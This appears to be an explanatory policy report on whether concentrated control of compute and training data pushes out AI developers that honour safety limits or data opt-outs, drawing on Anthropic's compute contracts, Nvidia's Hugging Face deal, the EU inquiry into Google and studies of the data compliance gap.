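# Do data and compute moats punish AI developers who accept safety and ethics constraints?

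## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier developers are the companies and institutes that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Training requires very large amounts of compute and data. Compute is the chips, data centers and power used for the calculations. Most of the data is text, code and images that other people made. A few firms control much of the supply of both compute and data.

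Some AI developers accept limits that their rivals do not, such as training only on material they have permission to use, holding a model back while they test it, or refusing certain customers. These limits can add expense, delay work or reduce performance, and a developer already short of chips or data may be less able to cope with those effects. The question is whether a few firms' control of data and compute drives such developers out of the market or gradually pressures them into giving up their limits.

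### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and, if they choose, leave out work whose owners object. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of these examples through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths, called weights, make up the finished model. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

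Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it selected examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. They also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. To deploy the model, developers add filters, a user interface and software tools, then sell access to the result or use it themselves.

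Developers also need compute after training, because every answer uses some. "Reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use much more, and by early 2026 the same experts attributed recent progress increasingly to post-training and to compute at the time of use. A shortage of chips therefore limits a developer both when it trains a model and when it serves customers. Conversations with users can also become training data for the next model, though Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, judged this effect minor compared with the savings from scale.

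Those savings are the core of what the industry calls a moat, an advantage in a needed input that rivals cannot cheaply copy or buy. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, at least about the most capable models. Training such a model is a huge fixed cost and serving one more customer is cheap, so the average cost falls as the customer base grows, and a newcomer must start large to compete at all. They expected fierce competition behind the frontier. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the memo's best evidence came from cheap models that trailed the leaders. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, also helps followers catch up cheaply, but it needs a stronger model to copy and so cannot by itself advance the frontier. A separate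 question is whether competition law would treat any of these inputs as an essential facility, which its owner may have to share.

### Data constraints and safety constraints

A data constraint is a developer's choice to train only on data that a license or the owner's consent allows it to use, or whose owner has not opted out. The clearest example is Apertus, a family of language models from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center. Website owners can use a file named robots.txt to state which automated crawlers may collect their pages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that the Swiss team followed those instructions and applied them retroactively. If an owner had opted out by January 2025, the team also removed that owner's pages from older collections, even if the crawl had been allowed at the time.

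A safety constraint is a choice to test, safeguard, delay or withhold a model, or to refuse some customers, because of risk. For example, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the safeguards that would make wide release acceptable did not yet exist. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model but gave launch partners and more than 40 other organizations access for defensive work, with free credits at first and a price per use afterwards.

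Accepting one kind of limit does not commit a developer to the other. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) that a federal judge had approved a settlement over copies that Anthropic took from pirate websites to train its Claude models. Anthropic held back Mythos, but it did not show the same restraint in collecting this data. Apertus shows the reverse combination. Its makers filtered toxic material and ran safety tests, but they also released it as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its weights. A developer cannot recall such a model, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. This may matter little at Apertus's level of capability. But a developer that released a far stronger model in the same way would give up the option of withholding it, even if it had sourced its data scrupulously.

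Some constraints are borderline, such as removing dangerous biology from a training set. This limits the developer's data, but it counts as a safety constraint because its purpose is to reduce risk. Safety and ethics constraints are worth distinguishing because a different moat makes each one more damaging to the developer. Respecting opt-outs hurts most when rivals hold data that nobody else can get, while months of testing hurt most when rivals have the compute to train another model in the meantime.

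### The claim as a chain

Put carefully, the claim that moats punish constrained developers has four links:

1. Rivals control an input that the constrained developer needs and cannot replace.
2. The constraint raises the developer's costs or lowers the performance of its models.
3. The loss feeds into later generations of models.
4. Customers, investors and governments do not make up for it.

The first link makes this a claim about moats rather than about competition in general. Competition can punish ethical behavior even when no input is scarce, as Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* with the example of child labor. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, it can cut its prices, and its competitors must then do the same or lose profits, which also makes them less willing to pay for good conduct. "The richer the competitor, the more it will pay for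 being ethical," Shleifer writes. A moat may therefore protect a constraint if the constrained developer owns the moat. The claim concerns developers shut out by the moat. If the first link fails, they may still suffer, but the cause is then ordinary competition, and opening up the inputs will not help much.

The disadvantages in the second link take several forms. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list money and time for testing, weaker performance, lost revenue from products a company declines to build, and the possible loss of the advantages of being first. But a constraint can also bring almost no disadvantage. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on all available web data and one trained only on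 data whose owners have not opted out. In small models, the gap was close to zero for general knowledge but visible in medicine. The second link can therefore hold for a developer that serves hospitals but not for one that sells a general chatbot.

A one-time loss, even a large one, does not exclude a developer that can absorb it. Exclusion requires the third link, in which a weaker or later model attracts fewer customers and less investment, leaving less money for compute and making the next model weaker again. Much therefore depends on the feedback strength, which is how much a lag in one generation cuts the compute budget for the next. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be low, because latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is an advantage.

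As for the fourth link, buyers who want safe products will pay more for them if they can tell which products are safe. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI can, and add that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. Governments and courts can correct for this by making unconstrained developers pay. The $1.5 billion settlement did so to some extent, at about $3,000 per pirated book. But in the same litigation, the court found that training on copyrighted books was not in itself illegal, so a rival that buys its books may train on them without the authors' consent.

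### Does fiercer competition mean less care?

The chain takes for granted that pressure from rivals erodes standards. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, show that this need not be so, and a stripped-down version of their argument is short enough to give here. Let *a* be the care a supplier takes with each unit it sells, and *p* the price. Care may annoy customers, as when a model refuses a harmless request, so they respond to a net price *n* = *p* + *φ*(*a*), where *φ*(*a*) is the annoyance in money terms. Care also costs the supplier *c*(*a*) per unit, and the supplier puts a value *v*(*a*) on the good it does per unit. If demand is *D*(*n*), the supplier's total payoff is

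[*p* − *c*(*a*) + *v*(*a*)] × *D*(*n*) = [*n* − *φ*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + *v*(*a*)] × *D*(*n*).

Whatever the net price, the best level of care is the one that maximizes *v*(*a*) − *φ*(*a*) − *c*(*a*). Demand does not appear in that expression, so harsher competition changes *D* and lowers the price but does not change the level of care. Intuitively, a scrupulous supplier loses more customers in a competitive market, but each lost customer was worth less to it.

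The result depends on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. The cost of care must rise in proportion to output. A filter that rejects one request in a thousand fits this condition, but a testing program that costs the same whether a model has ten customers or ten million fits it poorly. Prices must also be free to fall, but a supplier cannot keep cutting them once it can no longer cover its costs. Dewatripont and Tirole find that where customers prefer the less ethical product, nonprofits and highly ethical suppliers in this position end up imitating their less ethical rivals. A frontier developer could plausibly be in the same position, given how much training costs.

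### What "pushed out" can mean

Imitation of that sort is one of three outcomes the phrase covers. A developer can leave the market by closing, selling itself or giving up frontier training. It can stay in the market but fall behind. It can also drop the constraint and stay, perhaps even prosper.

Exit is the easiest outcome to see, but also the easiest to misread, because young companies fail for many reasons. The claim would be supported if a constrained developer left after losing compute, customers or funding because of its constraint, while unconstrained developers of similar size carried on. If both kinds fail at about the same rate, the constraint is probably not the cause. The survival of constrained developers over several generations of models would be more direct evidence against the claim.

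A developer falls behind if the gap between it and its competitors widens from one generation of models to the next. Such a widening would support the claim if the developers began with similar compute and money. A steady gap would show only that constraints put a developer at a disadvantage, and a constrained developer in the lead would be evidence against the claim. The Apertus team trained on at most 4,096 chips, a fraction of what leading developers use, so the gap between Apertus and the frontier doesn't show how much its consent rules held it back. Mythos is a better test of the effect of delay. Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, to the general public. According to the company, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 outscored the competing models from OpenAI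 and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. Anthropic kept its lead despite the delay, but this is a single case of a short delay by a rich developer.

Dropping the constraint is the hardest to establish, as the same release shows. Anthropic had said in April that wide access would wait for safeguards able to block the most dangerous outputs, and Fable 5 came with a system that hands risky requests, along with some legitimate ones, to a weaker model. The constraint therefore appears to have expired on the terms set for it rather than under pressure, though an outsider cannot tell whether competition shortened the wait. Stronger evidence of pressure would be a developer loosening a written commitment before meeting its conditions, especially if it cited its rivals as the reason. Loosening a rule because tests showed it was unnecessary would show only that the developer had learned something.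 Some constraints are also never adopted in the first place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summarizes a July 2026 statement, signed by staff of the leading laboratories, as saying that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Such a statement is good evidence of what developers fear, but weaker evidence of what would happen to them.

### Two opposed worries about remedies

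If the chain holds, the obvious remedy is to weaken the moat by breaking up the firms that control the inputs or making them share those inputs. This remedy raises two opposing concerns.

Leaving control of data and compute with a handful of firms carries several risks. Those firms could charge high prices, cut off businesses that depend on their models, and bend regulation to suit themselves, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures across the economy at once. There are also risks when more developers get data and compute. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts safety work to gain speed and its rivals, seeing their own position slip, have reason to do the same. They think established industries such as pharmaceuticals mostly avoid this because regulation and liability make safety failures expensive. Having more developers also creates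 more potential sources of proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous capabilities to other people, firms or states.

Vipra and Korinek give a reason to doubt that concentration and racing simply trade off against each other. Concentration may ease the pressure to cut corners, but it also gives a few firms more money and chips, and firms with monopoly profits can build powerful models sooner than many poorer firms could. Wider access to compute does not by itself favor careful developers either. A duty to supply compute to any rival that asks would help reckless entrants as well as scrupulous ones. Unless the access came with conditions, the constrained developer could end up with cheaper chips but more competitors willing to cut corners on safety.

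## Who controls frontier compute

A developer's rivals can use compute against it only if they control compute that it can't get elsewhere. A few companies dominate the supply, but most of those with the tightest control don't build AI models, and the suppliers that do build them compete with one another to rent out chips. This section follows the supply chain from the machines that print chips to the electricity that runs them, to show where companies both supply compute and build models.

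### From lithography to electricity

Jackson and Hogg (2025) surveyed the AI compute supply chain in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, written for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Their market-share figures are from 2024 and 2025 and use the industry's own categories, so a court might define the markets differently.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon, the other two large makers, have failed to bring the technology to market, which is strong evidence that entry is hard. ASML has also bought or invested in several of the suppliers a challenger would need, including makers of light sources and optical parts. In September 2025, it announced a $1.5 billion investment in Mistral, a French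 AI developer, for a stake of about 11%.

ASML's customers are foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had more than 60% of the foundry market in 2024, and about 90% of the market for the most advanced chips. Its management said 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation, used its technology. An advanced plant takes years to build, and the tools alone can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Intel, which had fallen behind, recently began large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion. TSMC has no AI models of its own to favor, but it still has to decide whose orders to fill first when its plants are full.

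Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and SK Hynix alone had over half the market in 2025. A newcomer would have to build very large plants in a business where prices rise and fall sharply. Specialist contractors used to handle packaging, the step that mounts chips in protective shells. TSMC, Samsung and Intel now do more of it themselves for advanced chips, so TSMC, which dominates fabrication, has a growing role in packaging too.

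Suppliers start to compete with developers at the next layer, accelerator design. Nvidia had over 80% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI, and gross margins above 70%. A rival chip takes years, thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and designers release a new generation every year or two. Entry is harder still because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another company's chips can mean replacing a whole set of tools. AMD is Nvidia's closest competitor. Google and Amazon have designed their own accelerators, which reduces their dependence on Nvidia much more than their dependence on TSMC. In China, where US export rules limit Nvidia's sales, Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the accelerator market in 2025 and Huawei had 28%.

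Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and invests in developers that buy its chips. Google competes more directly with other AI developers, since it designs accelerators, rents them out and uses them for its own Gemini models.

Most developers rent chips from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held over 60% of the world cloud market in 2025, and all three have their own AI products. Data centers take years to build and connect, and large operators have much lower costs per customer. But the chip shortage has created openings for others. Oracle signed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI in September 2025, and smaller companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda mainly rent out AI chips. Some of these newcomers rely on Nvidia, which has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032.

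Electricity is the most local layer, and grid owners are often local monopolies with no interest in AI models. The UK competition authority's cloud investigation found that power is the largest operating cost of a data center, and that a continuous supply is not always available where demand is already high. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought stakes in power suppliers or signed long contracts with them, and some of these contracts pay for restarting nuclear plants. Developers that arrive later may find the best sites taken.

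A bottleneck at ASML or TSMC raises prices and lengthens waits for every developer. Favoritism is a danger mainly at Nvidia and the cloud companies, which allocate scarce chips and have a stake in who gets them.

### How a developer without data centers gets compute

A frontier training run is too large and too long for hourly chip rental, so the developer reserves chips in advance, usually under contracts that run for years and commit it to a minimum volume. Suppliers want these contracts so they can be sure of recovering the cost of the buildings and chips, and customers sign them for fear of having no chips. The contracts make it harder for a developer to leave its supplier, as do the fees that some cloud companies charge for moving data out.

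A young developer often cannot afford such a contract, so the cloud company invests in the developer, which agrees to train and run its models on the investor's machines. In November 2024, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. A year later, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The deal secured Microsoft sales worth at least six times its investment and gave Anthropic access to chips before it had the revenue to pay for them.

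Long commitments are also a bet on demand. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

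### What Anthropic buys, and from whom

Anthropic's arrangements are unusually well documented because a company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose them, and Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. The November 10 version lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, up from $895.4 billion in an earlier version. Most of this is for computing and related infrastructure. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and about half of the total before the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

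Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The payments due in the coming year are about three times that rate, so the company needs to grow fast just to make them.

Anthropic's largest cloud commitments are to companies that also sell competing AI products. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google is due at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it.

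Terms like these put more money at risk when a developer accepts a safety constraint. At the rate due in the coming year, Anthropic would pay about $12 billion during a nine-week delay like the one between Mythos and Fable 5. It would not waste all of that, because it could use the chips to serve older models or train new ones. But a developer with a similar contract and one main product would be paying for machines while holding back the model meant to fund them.

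Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any one supplier. It runs its work on Google's and Amazon's accelerators and on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its software assigns each job to suitable chips, and Forlini reports that the company spent years building it. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this range of suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller laboratory has, but warns that contracted capacity may still lack power, permits or a working connection.

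Anthropic is also starting to set up its own data centers, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years, which gives some idea of what it costs to enter this layer. Anthropic still relies on its suppliers here, since Broadcom, a chip company, may provide $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a related arrangement in which a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion in debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

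### Renting from a rival

The most surprising supplier is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. The prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, as summarized in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), confirms the price. The payment covers capacity at two data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, though news reports often connect it with Colossus 1 alone. PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, put the capacity at more than 220,000 GPUs.

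By October the two companies had expanded the deal into a series of agreements, including the one from May, worth up to $120.5 billion in total through 2029. At full delivery Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated from its prospectus. That would be about $37 billion a year.

SpaceX's willingness to sell counts against the simplest version of the moat claim, that rivals who own compute keep it to themselves. SpaceX had idle chips and described the deal as a way to earn money from them. Idle accelerators are expensive to hold because a better generation is always a year or two away. Refusing Anthropic would have cost SpaceX billions of dollars, and Anthropic could have kept looking for chips elsewhere.

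But either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and Musk wrote publicly that SpaceX had requested the short term. Under the October terms, either side can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May. Before the deal grew, PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

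Replacing SpaceX's chips could be harder for Anthropic than paying for the move. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements that either depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits or carry termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that spending by the end of September 2027, so SpaceX could take its chips back well before most of that capacity exists. Anthropic has access for as long as SpaceX earns more by renting out the chips than by using them for its own models.

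The price limits who can follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic's short-term compute, which is more expensive than capacity booked years ahead, cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company could pay because investors had valued it at $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026). The Apertus team had less than a fiftieth as many chips as the first SpaceX deal covered. A university group with that kind of budget would gain little from finding a company willing to sell it compute.

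### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia is expanding from chips into the distribution of models. On September 3, 2026, it announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models and data, for $12.93 billion. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push into the software and tools that AI developers use. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and 500,000 datasets and has over 18 million users (方, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and has promised to keep the site open and usable with any cloud.

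*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. The legal news service MLex, in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, says the central issue in American and European reviews is likely to be whether the site stays neutral between different makers' hardware. If models on Hugging Face came to run more easily on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's or Google's, developers would have one more reason to stay with Nvidia. Developers of open-weight models have the most at stake, since they rely on others to host and run what they release.

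In late October the department had not yet made a second request, the formal demand for information that begins a deeper merger review. After a review, European regulators approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips work more efficiently, in December 2024 (PYMNTS, *Nvidia’s $700 Million Buyout of Run:ai Gets EU Approval, Deal Finalized*, 2025). That deal was far smaller, but it shows that regulators do not treat every Nvidia acquisition as a threat.

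Besides asking about Hugging Face, the Justice Department is conducting an older and broader investigation of Nvidia, which includes its $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that designed competing chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company. Two senators asked whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust law (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal*, 2026), and the department is looking into the same question.

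Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, as 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. This question matters more for access to compute, because if Nvidia did this, the number of chips a developer could get would depend partly on whether it bought Nvidia's other products. The investigation does not itself show wrongdoing.

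### Foreclosure or division of labor

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier weakens its rivals by cutting off or degrading something they need. A cloud company that owns part of one developer and has too few chips for all its customers can serve that developer first and make the others wait. It loses some sales now, but if the others fall behind, its partner wins their customers and the cloud company's stake gains value. Jackson and Hogg cite theoretical work in which this strategy is profitable in fast-changing markets, because a short-term loss leads to a better position later. The supplier can do this without refusing anyone outright, by delivering late, charging more or requiring customers to buy other products too.

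There is good evidence that suppliers could do this, but little evidence that they have. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might use what they learn about its business to compete with it. But companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The UK authority found that late deliveries from Nvidia in 2024 were a key reason one cloud provider lowered its revenue forecast, which shows how much a delay can hurt a buyer, whatever caused it.

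Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks the partnerships between large technology companies and independent AI developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labor. The large companies are good at raising money and running data centers, while the developers are good at research. A partnership adds a competitor by letting a developer enter the market without first building its own data centers. Developers usually deal with several large companies, which makes it hard for any one of them to shut a developer out. Those companies also compete with one another, and Barnett points out that technology leaders such as Nokia and BlackBerry lost their positions quickly. He compares regulators who act before harm has appeared to police who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

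His point about exclusivity is well supported. His main example is OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and OpenAI also signed large deals with Oracle, AMD and Broadcom in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic buys from four big suppliers. Cross-ownership also weakens suppliers' motive to deny developers compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic and would damage their own investments by cutting it off.

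The argument works less well further up the supply chain. Contracts with four cloud companies are little help if all four are waiting for chips from the same TSMC plants. Phones are not a close parallel either, since Apple could buy the parts it needed to challenge Nokia, whereas only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Jackson and Hogg note that the organization of many of these physical layers has been fairly stable. The OECD's more recent *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that advantages in areas such as cloud services could concentrate digital markets further.

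If foreclosure does occur, it would most likely hurt developers without a large investor or a large budget. Anthropic held back a model on safety grounds and still had four of the most powerful suppliers among its backers, so a safety constraint does not by itself make a developer lose priority for compute. It can have that effect indirectly if the developer turns away so much revenue that it can no longer afford compute contracts, or if it refuses an investor's terms on principle.

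Barnett sees a likely market failure in AI's market for data. Developers have used copyrighted work on a vast scale without permission, and he argues that stronger copyright enforcement would lead them to license it. If he is right, a developer that pays for its data loses more from weak enforcement than from anyone's control of chips.

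## Training data: who controls it and what using only permitted data costs

Barnett's point about copyright assumes that a developer can choose between taking data and paying for it. Some data is not for sale because the company that holds it trains its own models. For the rest, how much a developer loses through restraint depends on how much useful text remains after it discards what it has no permission to use, and on what happens to rivals that don't discard such text.

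### Four kinds of data

Most pretraining text comes from the open web. Zheng (2025), in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, notes that several well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA, were pretrained entirely on publicly available sources. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Developers cannot lock their rivals out of this material. A website can use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay out, but crawlers can ignore the request, so it excludes only the developers that choose to honor it.

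The barrier to using licensed archives, such as newspapers, scientific journals and publishers' backlists, is price. Owners can sell the same material to many developers, so they usually have reason to deal with everyone. But Zheng points out that the largest technology companies can pay license fees that smaller developers can't.

Platform data is the hardest kind for rivals to obtain. Companies that run video sites, social networks or search engines collect material that exists nowhere else, and they can write terms of use that bar other developers from using it. They can also change which of this data they train on. Meta said in July 2023 that it had trained Llama 2 without data from its own products, and about two months later it said it had trained newer AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Search logs, which record what people searched for and which results they chose,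 are closed to outsiders unless a regulator intervenes. The European Union (EU) did so in July 2026, when it ordered Google to share search data with rivals, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026).

Every developer with a popular chatbot has records of its users' conversations that nobody else has. Zheng describes a loop in which more use brings more feedback, which improves the model, but agrees with Vipra and Korinek that this is not the main source of improvement. The records are most useful in post-training. Restraint here means not training on private conversations, and some developers have relaxed it. In August 2025 Anthropic, which until then had not trained on consumers' chats by default, announced that it would train on the chats of users who left a setting switched on.

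Public text may also run short. Zheng cites a forecast that, if current trends continue, developers will be training on all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. If that happens, archives and platform data will matter more, and access to those depends on money or ownership.

### The European inquiry into Google

Google owns both the largest video site and the largest search engine, and on December 9, 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into how it uses their content for AI. In *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission says it suspects Google of imposing unfair terms on publishers and video creators, and of giving itself privileged access to their content, which would put developers of rival models at a disadvantage.

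People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them, including to train generative models, and Google does not pay them for it. YouTube's policies forbid other developers to train on the same videos, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* explains. These rules leave creators no way to let every developer use a video, or to let none use it. If the European Commission proves its case, these practices may be an abuse of a dominant position, which Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids.

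The dispute with publishers concerns search. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators were worried about an unfair advantage from Google's use of content in AI Overviews, which are written summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. A publisher can tell Google not to train its Gemini models on a site, but if the publisher blocks the crawler that builds the search index, the site disappears from search results. Few publishers can accept that. They can block a start-up's crawler without losing their place in search results, so opt-outs can strengthen Google.

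Google announced a new opt-out in June 2026, as British regulators ordered it to let publishers restrict the use of their content (Reuters, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). The European Commission then asked publishers whether the opt-out was enough, with answers due by August 28 (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, 2026). In October, five French publisher groups submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on July 22. The investigation was still open then, and fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026).

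Those later steps are mostly about publishers' traffic and pay. An opt-out would help publishers, but neither it nor a fine would give rival developers any YouTube videos. French media have separately asked the French competition authority to make Google pay for publishers' work (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Requiring payment would reduce Google's cost advantage over developers that already pay, but it would leave the YouTube policy as it is.

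### The case that data is no barrier

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar deny that data keeps newcomers out of generative AI. Both work at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that generally favors free markets. They argue that every business has entry costs, and that such a cost is a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy meant to fix it. They therefore treat data as an ordinary capital cost, which a promising company can meet by raising money.

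As evidence, Abbott and Marar point to the companies that have entered the market. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In December 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, had about 74% of the chatbot market by one count, and Google's Gemini had under 15%, although Google has far more data about its users than OpenAI. They also argue that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. A face-recognition system for a diverse city will do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million of one sex or race, and adding faces eventually stops helping much. When real data is scarce, developers can generate synthetic data, which are artificial examples that imitate real ones.

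Much of this is sound for developers in general. OpenAI overtook companies with much more user data, and the seventeen laboratories would be hard to explain if platform data were indispensable. Market share is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had a head start and a famous name, as Abbott and Marar acknowledge.

The argument is much weaker for a developer with a data constraint, because most of the plentiful data it relies on is material such a developer would refuse. Abbott and Marar observe that anyone can scrape public posts from Facebook and Instagram, but that doesn't help a company that wants the consent of the people who wrote them. They also list the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, among the free datasets that lower the cost of entry. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites the Pile as an example of a dataset that copyright owners forced offline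 because it contained unlicensed work.

Kandpal and colleagues also left out all synthetic data, meaning text written by language models, because it is not settled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. A developer this strict loses one of the main substitutes for the data it has given up. Synthetic data also has a technical drawback. Abbott and Marar acknowledge that models trained heavily on it can lose accuracy over successive generations, a problem researchers call model collapse.

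Whether a license fee counts as a barrier also depends on the definition. If one developer pays the fee and its competitor does not, the fee can determine which of them survives, though an antitrust lawyer may be right that it is an ordinary cost of doing business.

### What honoring opt-outs costs a small model

Measuring what a developer loses by using only permitted data requires two models that differ only in their data. Fan and colleagues trained such a pair. They used FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and a second version of it without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. The second version had 8% fewer tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. They trained one model on each version, each with 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and 100 billion tokens of training.

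If *S* is a model's score on some task, the data compliance gap for that task is

gap = *S*(all data) − *S*(permitted data),

so a positive number means that restraint hurt. Over ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the unrestricted model averaged 42.5 and the compliant one 42.8, a gap of −0.3. That small advantage for restraint comes from a single test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without it, the compliant model would trail by about 0.3 points, which is also too little to mean anything.

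Fan and colleagues then simulated a much larger boycott by also removing 1,158 news publishers. The average barely changed, to 42.6. They think this is because other sites repeat or republish what newspapers report. The compliant model did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and was easier to mislead with statements altered to be false.

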